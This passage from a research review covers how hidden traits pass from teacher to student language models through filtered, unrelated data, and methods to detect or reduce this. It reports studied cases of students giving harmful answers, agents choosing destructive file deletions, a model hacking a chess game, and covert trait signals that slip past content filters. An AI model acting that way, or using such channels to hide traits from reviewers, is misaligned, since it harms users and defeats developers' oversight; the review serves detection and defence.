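standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in two examples' scores. With 600 examples and independent errors, *D* is 2.4 and accuracy rises to 89%. If only 30% of the set was in the data, the average shift is 0.3*d*, and reaching the same accuracy takes about eleven times as many examples.

Even a small correlation between errors on different examples limits how much more data can improve accuracy. With ρ = 0.01, 600 examples give an accuracy of 68%, and no number of examples can raise it above 69%. Errors are correlated when the student handles a whole collection unusually well for a reason other than the teacher having trained on it, such as a common style. A reference set from the same source shares this advantage, so comparing the two cancels it. An artist who randomly withheld part of a portfolio from publication would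 have such a reference set, but one who published everything might not.

Pooling examples also helps in tests of which model was the teacher. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of distillation inference, found that signals from single examples barely separated distilled students from independently trained models, but combining the signals over a set separated the two groups perfectly.

Tracing behavior to one teacher training example is realistic only in a few narrow cases. The example has to be unusual enough to change the teacher noticeably by itself, the student's data should include soft labels on similar inputs, and the investigator must be able to retrain many pipelines. Alternatively, the teacher may have copied the example into the generated data, where a search can find it. Searching a large collection for members (examples that were in the teacher's training data) is much harder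 than testing one suspected example. At one setting, Jagielski and colleagues' test on the student's training images flagged 1 in 1,000 members and 1 in 10,000 non-members. At those rates, if 1% of the candidates were members, only about 9% of the flagged examples would be members.

The firm's case meets none of these conditions. Its student trained on sampled algebra, Company B's introductory dialogues probably number in the thousands and resemble one another, and nobody outside Company B can retrain the teacher. The firm might find evidence that these dialogues as a group affected its assistant if it could obtain similar ones that Company B had not used, but it would have no basis for singling out any one dialogue.

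## Experiments in which traits pass through unrelated data

A student can acquire a trait from text that never mentions it, even if it receives only sampled answers and no probabilities. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, introduced the experiment that most later work follows:

1. Take a base model that already follows instructions, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano.
2. Give it a trait to make the teacher, with either a system prompt or fine-tuning. One such prompt tells the model that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
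3. Ask the teacher for data in a narrow area, such as continuations of number sequences, computer code, or step-by-step reasoning about mathematics problems.
4. Discard anything that refers to the trait. For number sequences, the filter keeps only answers that match a strict format.
5. Fine-tune the original base model on what remains, without the system prompt, to make the student.
6. Ask the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" and compare its answers with those of the base model and of a control student, trained on numbers that the base model wrote without the prompt.

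The control student is needed because training on thousands of number sequences could change a model's answers whatever the teacher's trait.

*Nature* published the study by Cloud and colleagues in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the study's 2025 version, students of owl-loving teachers named owls 48 percentage points more often than the base model did. Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, which give harmful or malicious answers. Students trained on these teachers' numbers gave harmful answers too, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

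### How far back each chain leads

The owl preference can be traced only to a sentence in a system prompt. Cloud and colleagues made the misaligned teacher by fine-tuning a model on insecure code (programs with security flaws), so its misalignment can be traced to its training data. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model endorse extremist politics and rule by AI, even though the training data contains only code.

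The original study's clearest complete chain from a teacher's training data to a student's behavior begins with insecure code. Fine-tuning on this code made the teacher misaligned. The teacher then wrote reasoning about mathematics problems, and a filter kept only correct answers with unobjectionable reasoning. The student trained on this filtered data became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. An investigator searching for harmful opinions would find none in the student's data and only flawed programs in the teacher's fine-tuning data. The experiment links the student's behavior to the insecure code as a whole but does not show which programs mattered.

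*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) extended the chain beyond two models by making each student the next student's teacher. Traits that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

Later experiments trained teachers on other known datasets. The first three rows of this table come from *Beyond Owls*, and the last from *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026).

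| Teacher's fine-tuning data | Student's training data | Result for the student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 inputs and outputs of a random neural network | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions, with soft labels | Predicts 38% of the variation in the network's outputs | 27% for a linear fit |
| 39,600 letter-counting problems | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | Counts correctly 59.8% of the time | 27.3% for the base model |
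| 2,509 questions, including 226 with a female name and a French answer | 90,000 number sequences, with soft labels | Answers in French to 23.5% of questions with a female name | 0.0% for questions without one |
| 150 tasks solved by deleting something | 64 to 245 plans for harmless tasks | Chooses a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks | 6.9% for a student whose teacher learned reversible actions |

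The random network gives the strongest evidence that information from the teacher's training data can reach the student, because a base model can't already have learned an arbitrary function that the researchers had just invented. A base model does already have some disposition to name owls or write harmful text, and distillation might only strengthen it. The teacher predicted 92% of the variation in the function's outputs, so the student acquired only part of what the teacher had learned. When trained on sampled tokens instead of soft labels, the student predicted none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four whole numbers.

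The student also learned the French rule from sampled tokens, but this took 4.5 million number sequences. The share of questions with a female name that it answered in French peaked at 17.0% and was 8.5% at the end of training. The 90,000 sequences in the table were also a favorable selection, since the team kept the half of the answers most characteristic of the teacher.

*Beyond Owls* also reports a student that learned to cheat at chess from number sequences. It tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the base model and at most 7.3% for the control students. The teacher cheated because of a steering vector, which the team found by rewarding cheating and wins, so the student's behavior traces back to a reward rather than to a training set.

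### Distilled agents and the choice of control

Dang and colleagues worked with agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Their teacher learned to delete files and accounts, then wrote plans for tasks that called for no deletion. The team discarded every plan that contained a word such as "remove" or "erase" or named a destructive tool. They gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, which it could delete or archive.

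The base model chose a destructive action first in 1.2% of these tasks, but not all of the rise to 35.5% came from the deletion training. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Dang and colleagues suggest that the short plans written by the fine-tuned teachers taught students to commit to an action at once. The most informative control is the one in the table, whose teacher learned from the same 150 tasks but with solutions that used reversible tools instead of destructive ones. The difference of 28.6 points from this control is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the deletions.

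The effect persisted when agents could investigate before acting and their actions had consequences. The student destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the base model.

Results varied widely between runs. The three students behind the 35.5% average scored 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. In one round of filtering, an AI auditor removed only one of the 1,200 plans, and retraining without that plan raised the lowest-scoring student from 8.8% to 27.8%. A single student's score is therefore weak evidence of whether a trait passes.

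The filtering may have helped transmit the trait. It removed 39% to 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the teacher's trait affected which prompts survived. Heavy filtering can't fully explain the effect, because larger models lost little data and still showed it. At 14 billion parameters, the student chose destructive actions first in 33.1% of tasks, compared with 3.8% for its base model. A useful further control would be to train a student on the reversible teacher's answers to only the prompts that survived the deletion filter.

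Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student when the teacher writes none of the training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as tutoring or giving advice, then used these teachers to train students on harmless prompts. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, passed on more misalignment than training on the teacher's text, and about as much as soft labels did.

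Changing the prompts, such as to mathematics problems, affected how much misalignment the student acquired. The teacher determined where the misalignment was strongest, usually on the kind of request where the teacher had learned to misbehave. A student that is most harmful when tutoring could therefore be evidence that its teacher was trained on harmful tutoring, even if the student's own training data contains none.

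### Whether the filters simply missed something

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that references to the teacher's traits may have remained in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues looked for such references by reading many examples, asking language models to classify the data, and showing a model examples in its prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of these methods reliably found the traits. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones were associated with a trait.

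*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), an independent replication, had a similar result. A simple classifier trained to distinguish a trait teacher's number sequences from a control teacher's had an AUC of 0.53, barely above chance.

A search that finds no references to a trait in the numbers can't prove that there are none, so the results for different base models are stronger evidence. A GPT-4.1 nano student acquired traits from numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, but a Qwen2.5 student did not. If the numbers contained references with a general meaning, the Qwen2.5 student should have been able to learn from them too, since Qwen2.5 students do acquire traits from teachers based on Qwen2.5.

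Gisler and colleagues tested the objection by fixing the meaning of the text in advance. They used system prompts to tell teacher models to love an animal, then had them paraphrase 1,000 given sentences. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the sentences were about unrelated subjects, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points compared with a student of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, it rose by 18.1 points. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 points with unrelated sentences and 12.8 with insults. A check found softened or reversed insults in fewer than 0.5% of the accepted paraphrases, so leftover praise for the animals is an unlikely explanation.

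The data can still differ in visible ways. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, a classifier using only word counts perfectly separated the deletion teacher's plans from the base model's, mostly by style. The reversible teacher wrote in the same style, but its student stayed much closer to the base model, so a visible difference does not necessarily carry the trait.

### What the teacher and student have to share

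Cloud and colleagues found that traits also passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched". Later work found transfer between different models when the prompts were broad in meaning.

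Dang and colleagues' result for different model families doesn't show that the trait crossed between them, because the experiment had no matching control for Qwen. A Qwen student of their Llama deletion teacher chose destructive actions first in 25.5% of tasks, compared with 16.2% for its base model. That increase of 9.3 points is smaller than the 15.2-point increase in a Llama student whose teacher had no deletion training.

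The same-base condition makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation unless Company B built its model from the same open base. The firm should check which base Company B used before looking for hidden signals in the algebra.

An experiment with a small image classifier makes the role of shared starting weights easier to see. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights the teacher started from and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

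The student trains on neither digit images nor the ten digit outputs, yet it can classify real digits when tested through those outputs. Cloud and colleagues introduced this experiment, and Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it with 100 seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing, and ranged from 26% to 76%. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognize 3s without seeing any, but it had received the teacher's probability of a 3 for other digits.

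Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, investigated which weights the teacher and student have to share. They gave the student new random weights in all its hidden layers, and it still learned to classify digits if it had enough extra outputs. The student could even have a different architecture. But when they randomized the weights leading to the digit outputs, accuracy fell to chance. Those weights received no training in the student, so they had to be compatible with the teacher's from the start. Randomizing the weights leading to the extra outputs also severely weakened the effect.

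The students did worse when they were much smaller or much wider than the teacher, or when the task had more classes. A language model uses the same output layer for numbers and animal names, so the experiment can't directly show which of the language model's weights have to match.

### Where transfer weakens or fails

The original GPT-4.1 experiments are now hard to repeat because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for those models. Van der Weijden and colleagues used three open models instead. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, found a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B, and saw almost none in Ministral 8B. Results also depended on the trait. When the Qwen teacher was prompted to love Donald Trump, its student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But when the teacher was prompted to love elephants, dogs or tigers, its student named that animal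 less often than the control did.

Traits passed less strongly through chess moves than through numbers. They passed more strongly through shorter numbers than through longer ones, although the team had expected the opposite. After training on numbers from an animal-loving teacher, some Qwen students gave valid answers to the question only about half the time, compared with 99% for the control.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven more kinds of data in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, all with Qwen2.5-7B. Five were lists of colors, names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. The other two were reasoning about common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. At least some animal preferences passed through each kind. Lists of names transmitted preferences for all nine animals tested. With summaries, the student of the teacher that preferred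 whales named whales nearly 100% of the time, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

Students trained on reasoning named the animal much more often when the test question also asked them to reason step by step. Other studies have found the same sensitivity to prompts. Gisler and colleagues cite work by Simon Schrodi and collaborators in which rewording the student's prompts to differ from the teacher's weakened transfer.

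*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that the effect is brittle. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Traits transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks and did not transfer when the team trained all the model's weights.

How often a student showed the trait also depended on the system prompt. The base Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named them 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one. An investigator who tests a student with a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss a trait.

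The paper's title is too broad if it is meant to cover every form of subliminal learning, because the digit classifier shows the effect without LoRA. But for language models trained on sampled text, the paper's results are a good reason not to assume that a trait will pass during full fine-tuning. The original GPT-4.1 results can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

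Calling a whole model immune is also risky. Nief and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, but Dang and colleagues found that a deletion habit passed between copies of Llama 3.1 8B. A conditional trait can also pass in one experiment and fail in another. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behavior. However, that teacher followed its rule much less reliably than the teacher that answered in French.

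### Students that acquire a related trait

Most of these experiments test only for the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also measured changes in other traits. For cities, colors and animals, they made 30 teachers, each with a different favorite, and measured how much each student's log-probability rose for each of the 30 answers. This gives a 30-by-30 table for each category, with the teacher's trait in the rows and the student's answer in the columns. They used five models and several kinds of data.

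In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. The gains were concentrated among related traits. A teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than its probability of "emerald". When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's log-probability was 10.89 higher than a control student's for "red", but only 0.16 higher for "vermilion".

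The teacher's attitude can also be lost in the transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favorite color 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it. But even the students of crimson-hating teachers gave "crimson" a higher probability than the base model did. An investigator tracing a student's liking for red should therefore consider teachers that preferred related colors, and a small rise in the probability of "crimson" could come from a teacher that hated it.

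## How traits pass through unrelated data and how to find them

When a teacher and student start from the same parameters, training the student to copy any of the teacher's outputs tends to move it toward the teacher as a whole. Cloud and colleagues proved this for a single small training step. This effect is how number sequences from a teacher that prefers owls can give a student the same preference. Researchers have since looked for the tokens that carry a trait and studied what the student learns from them.

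### One small step from a shared start

Let both models start from parameters θ₀, and suppose the teacher's own training moved it a short distance *v*, to θ₀ + *v*. For any input, let *J* be the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each parameter. To a first approximation, the teacher's output differs from the student's by *Jv*. If the student minimizes half the squared difference, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves it by

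$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,v$$

The inner product of this movement with the teacher's is

$$v^{\top}\Delta\theta=\eta\,v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,v=\eta\,\lVert Jv\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the result holds for every input, whatever it is about. With soft labels, the Fisher information matrix *F*, which measures how strongly each parameter change alters the model's probabilities, replaces *J*ᵀ*J*, and the inner product still can't be negative. (When the two models have the same parameters, the mixed derivative in the chained influence formula is −*F*.)

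For example, suppose the teacher's two parameters moved by (0.3, −0.1) and the output on some unrelated input has the Jacobian (2, 1). Then *Jv* is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, 0.05), and the inner product with the teacher's movement is 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025. The student's second parameter moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overall movement was toward the teacher. If the Jacobian were (1, 3), *Jv* would be zero and the student would learn nothing from that input.

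Suppose *v* was a small gradient step on the teacher's training loss. The student's step then lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student never trains on the teacher's training data. This is how a student can learn to classify digits by matching three meaningless outputs on random noise.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar derivation to that digit experiment and shows that the number of extra outputs limits how many directions of change can pass through each input. It also argues that noise works better than structured images because noise activates more of the network.

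### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the original proof as local to the models' shared starting point. Once the models have moved away from that point, the Jacobian changes, and many different parameter changes can reproduce the same outputs.

At every step of the digit classifier's training run, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The two pointed in compatible directions on 78% of steps, but they were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075. This slight alignment still caused the transfer. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each step, the student's digit accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, about the level of guessing, but it matched the extra outputs as well as before.

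Sampled text weakens the guarantee because a sampled token represents the teacher's probabilities only on average, so a single step can move the student away from the teacher. Filtering can also change that average. Adam can weaken the guarantee too, because its scaling of the steps can make the inner product negative.

If the student starts at θ₀ + *d* instead of θ₀, its distance from the teacher is *v* − *d*, and the inner product becomes

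$$\eta\,v^{\top}J^{\top}J\,(v-d)$$

This inner product can be negative, because the student is also correcting for the difference between the starting points. If the two models have different shapes, it isn't defined. The theorem therefore can't explain transfer between unrelated bases. It also doesn't predict which traits will noticeably change a student's behavior.

### Which tokens carry the trait

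Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that some number tokens and animal tokens are entangled. A language model computes every token's logit from the same internal state, using a separate output vector for each. If the vectors for "owl" and some number overlap, a change that makes the number more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Zur and colleagues suggested that filtering out low-probability tokens might prevent transfer, since entangled tokens usually have low probabilities.

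Simon Schrodi and collaborators tested this account by training students without the entangled tokens. The students still acquired the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, so filtering those tokens would not be enough. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement contributes in the number-sequence experiment but isn't the main cause.

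The evidence for entanglement also depends on how researchers measure it. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that an animal and a number can vary together in a model's outputs, or have similar output vectors, even if the internal state behind one does not control the other. In two Qwen models, which split numbers into several tokens, one apparent effect disappeared when the comparison used only numbers of the same length.

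Schrodi and collaborators instead located the signal in divergence tokens. When teachers with different favorite animals always choose their most likely token, their number sequences differ only at these few positions. Leaving the divergence tokens out of the student's loss largely prevented transfer. Finding them requires several teachers that differ only in the trait.

In small models, much of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with synthetic ones drawn from its number distribution, between 40% and 92% of the transfer remained across four traits and three versions of Pythia-160M. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) cites Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers within answers destroyed the signal. The order of words or numbers may therefore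 matter more in some models than in others, so an investigator who checks only number frequencies or only order could miss the signal.

### A direction that the student learns

Neither token account explains how a student that imitates numbers starts talking about cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that the student learns a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations. In their main experiments, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the teacher its trait with a system prompt, and trained each student with a rank-8 LoRA adapter on 10,000 filtered number sequences.

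They measured two vectors, averaging the activations *h* over many number prompts *x*:

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{base}}(\text{trait prompt},x)-h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)\right]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)-h_{\text{base}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)\right]$$

The first is the shift caused by the teacher's prompt, and the second is the shift caused by the student's training. During training, the student's shift became closely aligned with the teacher's. For control students, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1. Four interventions tested whether these vectors cause the transfer:

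| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher's vector while it writes numbers, but keep its prompt | Almost none of the trait reaches the student |
| Remove the teacher's prompt and add its vector instead | The student acquires the trait |
| Restore the base model's activations along the student's vector | The student loses more than half of the trait |
| Add the student's vector to the untrained base model | The base model shows the trait much more often |

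The first and third interventions test whether the vectors are necessary, and the other two test whether they are sufficient. Together they are strong evidence that one direction accounts for most, but not all, of the effect.

The account also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues added vectors for 16 animals to the base model, one at a time, and measured how often it named each animal. This rate had a correlation of 0.752 with how often a student named the animal after training. The vectors for four animals, including giraffes and frogs, never made the base model name them, and none of these preferences passed to a student. Even random vectors passed from teacher to student, but they had no recognizable effect on behavior.

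Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low training loss without passing on the trait. Blank and colleagues traced this to a few adapter parameters with very large gradients, which overwhelmed the weak signal along the teacher's vector. Adam takes smaller steps for those parameters. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so its guarantee of non-negative alignment isn't enough to produce a visible trait in a language model. Blank and colleagues note that another group obtained transfer with tuned plain gradient descent, but they could not reproduce the result themselves.

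Full fine-tuning also failed to raise the preference above the base model's level in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. Students could still learn a steering vector this way, but less strongly and less consistently. Blank and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why adaptive scaling is necessary. They also acknowledge that transfer was much weaker in Gemma and that their results were less clear after ten passes through the data than after two. Their main evidence comes from prompted teachers, but they report a similar result for a fine-tuned teacher in an appendix. The fine-tuned case matters more for tracing because the teacher's trait comes from its training data.

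The learned change can be tied to particular words in the prompt. Nief and colleagues switched on a student's adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the standard system prompt and recovered most of the animal preference. When they switched it on everywhere except at that word, very little of the preference appeared. This helps explain why testing a student with a different system prompt can hide a trait.

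### Why it takes so much data

Most demonstrations use thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether small datasets contain too little information about the trait or too much noise. They gave the teacher a known steering vector and froze everything in the student except its own vector. They trained students on the same number sequences, using either sampled tokens or soft labels.

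The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences with soft labels, but it remained well short of that with sampled tokens, even after tens of thousands of sequences. A small dataset therefore already contained the information, but sampling noise obscured it.

Yet the first training step was almost identical with both kinds of label, and in both cases it pointed poorly toward the teacher's vector. This is because the first step follows *F* times the vector, not the vector itself. Directions that strongly affect the numbers (those with high curvature) dominate, even if they matter little for the trait. Further training corrects this distortion. If a direction has curvature λ, the share of the teacher's vector that a soft-label student has recovered in that direction after *k* steps is

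$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$$

Suppose the teacher's vector has two equal components, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.5. After 100 steps the student has recovered essentially all of the first component and 39% of the second. After 1,000 steps it has recovered 99% of the second.

With sampled tokens, the same correction amplifies the noise. If the student trains on *N* independent tokens until it fits them fully, the standard error in a direction is about

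$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\lambda}}$$

With *N* = 100 tokens, the errors in the example are 0.1 and 1.0. If each component has size 1, the noise in the second is as large as the signal. With 10,000 tokens, the errors fall to 0.01 and 0.1.

Chen and colleagues observed this trade-off in Qwen2.5-7B. With 500 sequences and sampled tokens, the student's error was lowest after 100 updates. By 1,000 updates, it was 2.8 times its level before training. Each doubling of the data delayed the best stopping point, from 100 updates to 190, 330, 560 and 880. Sampling new answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, because both reduce noise in the labels, while training repeatedly on the same answers does not.

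It is still unclear whether this explains ordinary fine-tuning, since these students learned only one vector. But the result suggests that an investigator who can query the teacher should collect several answers to each prompt, or the teacher's probabilities if they are available.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, studied how weak signals add up in students with LoRA adapters. They scored each answer *r* to a prompt *p* by how much more likely the trait prompt makes it:

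$$G(p,r)=\log P(r\mid\text{trait prompt},p)-\text{average of }\log P(r\mid\text{neutral prompt},p)$$

The average of *G* can't be negative for answers written by the teacher, although many individual scores are negative. In Qwen and Llama models, the correlation between an example's score and its immediate effect on the student was only 0.05 to 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted the data into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and the student's movement toward the trait was 0.77 to 0.85.

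The second set of correlations uses ten students per setting and compares group averages, so it doesn't show that any single score became more accurate. Movement along the trait direction didn't always change behavior. Preference for owls fell sharply from the highest-scoring to the lowest-scoring Qwen groups, but only the highest-scoring Llama group showed an advantage.

### Finding a trait without knowing what to look for

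The scores above require someone to name the trait first. Reading the data doesn't help identify it, because the signal may be a slight shift in the frequency of ordinary tokens, which is connected to owls only in the model's parameters. Egan and colleagues filtered their datasets with word rules and then with GPT-4.1, but the remaining data still passed on the traits.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that best explains the data. If a teacher with prompt *s*\* wrote the answers, the expected loss of the base model under another prompt *s* is

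$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{entropy of the teacher's answers}+D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(\cdot\mid s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s)\right)$$

The second term measures how far the answers under *s* differ from the teacher's, and it is zero when *s* is the teacher's prompt. In principle, then, the prompt with the lowest loss reveals the trait. Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so their method, SALVE, approximates the search:

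1. Freeze the base model and put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go. Train these vectors to make the number sequences as likely as possible.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into readable text.
3. Build the text a sentence at a time, keeping the candidates that best predict a sample of the data.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on each of four animal datasets, and it named the animal in 18 of the 20 runs. LARGO, an earlier method that also turns trained vectors into text, succeeded in 17. Seven other methods never did, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and repeatedly proposed prompts. The base model named the right animal 88% of the time when given SALVE's prompts, 98% with the original prompts, and 5% with Qwen's standard prompt.

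SALVE also worked on data from Llama 3 models whose students had shown almost no change. A trait can be present in the generated data without reaching the student, so detecting it in the data doesn't prove that it caused the student's behavior. Adding 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt during training and testing made the trait appear in these students, as did training only their input embeddings (the vectors that represent each token).

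The method can also find traits in preference data that a teacher selected but did not write. Hu and colleagues used it on selections that encouraged sycophancy or misalignment. For almost all the student models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that described the trait well, but some prompts contained invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt about sycophancy. All the main datasets had a deliberately hidden trait, so the success rates may not hold for ordinary distillation data with several weaker effects.

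Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's parameters instead. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher write datasets for several different tasks, then fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each. The teacher's trait should change every copy in much the same way, while changes related to the tasks should vary. If Δ̄ is the average parameter change and *S* is the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated trait direction is

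$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose a trait has an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01, while a mathematical ability has an average change of 5 and a variance of 4. The ability's average change is five times the trait's, but after the division the trait's value is 80 times the ability's.

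The team tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B by estimating a direction from nine datasets at a time and applying it to a student trained on a tenth dataset. Removing the direction suppressed the student's animal preference while largely preserving its performance on the task. Subtracting the direction five to eight times made the student mention the animal even when answering unrelated questions, so someone who doesn't know what to test for can still discover the trait. But subtracting this much reverses the original change, so these mentions don't show whether the teacher liked or disliked the animal.

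STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait. Its proof assumes that the trait affects every dataset consistently and isn't useful for the tasks. The experiments used the same trait prompt throughout. The paper doesn't give an overall detection rate to compare with SALVE's 18 of 20.

### Reducing transfer during training

A developer who doesn't know which trait the data carries can limit how far the student moves from its base model early in training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for differences between the student's and base model's token probabilities. They keep the penalty at full strength for the first pass through the data, then gradually reduce it to zero.

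When students trained on mathematical reasoning, the penalty lowered the average increase in the probability of the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. Students gained 22.2 points on school mathematics problems with the penalty and 23.0 without it, although Llama 3's gain fell by 7.3 points. Penalties worked better early in training than late. The method had little effect in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, where accuracy fell only to 49.0%, so it reduces transfer in some settings but does not block it in general.

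A developer who knows the trait can use a narrower penalty. Liu and colleagues penalized only movement along the trait direction, which reduced malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5% with little loss of performance on the main task.

### Whether attribution finds the responsible data

Searching the generated data for text about owls would find nothing, but influence scores don't depend on a text's topic. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals for each. They scored the number sequences by their estimated effect on the model's naming the animal, split them into tenths by score, and trained new students on each tenth. They compared EK-FAC with two simpler methods based on cosine similarity between gradients.

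EK-FAC worked more reliably when they scored individual tokens than when they scored whole sequences. With token scores, it ranked the data usefully in every setting, and the difference between students trained on the top and bottom tenths was 0.25 to 1.30 times the effect of training on all the data. With sequence scores, this difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine settings. The simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings tested.

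The best case was a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, where the top-scoring 10% of tokens had the same effect as the whole dataset. Divergence tokens made up 60% of the top 1%. Selecting divergence tokens directly usually worked better than EK-FAC, but it requires extra teachers, which an investigator rarely has. In some Llama and OLMo settings, the lowest-scoring tokens transmitted the preference about as well as the highest-scoring ones, and Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why.

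A chained estimate should keep each token's effect on the student separate, because averaging over a sequence can hide a few important tokens among many irrelevant ones. Liu and colleagues' results also support summing over the whole generated dataset.

Weckbecker and colleagues traced the preference only as far as the numbers. Their teachers had learned it from question-and-answer pairs about the animal, and a system prompt reinforced it. The same design could test tracing all the way back to the teacher's training data if the prompt were removed and unrelated examples were mixed into that data. A good estimate of influence should then rank the animal pairs highest.

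Steering vectors might make it possible to search the teacher's data with less compute when both models share a base. An investigator could measure the direction that distillation added to the student, then use the teacher's activation along that direction as the behavior in an ordinary influence calculation on the teacher. This would avoid scoring the generated data, but it would miss any part of the trait that the vector doesn't capture. We know of no test of this method.

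## Which habits of reasoning students come from the teacher's reinforcement learning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. A student trained on these traces often picks up the teacher's abilities and also its habits, such as checking results, abandoning one approach for another, or writing at great length. Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of these habits, because it rewards correct answers and so strengthens any way of working that tends to produce them. But the traces also reflect the teacher's pretraining and fine-tuning, and the student may have had the habits before distillation.

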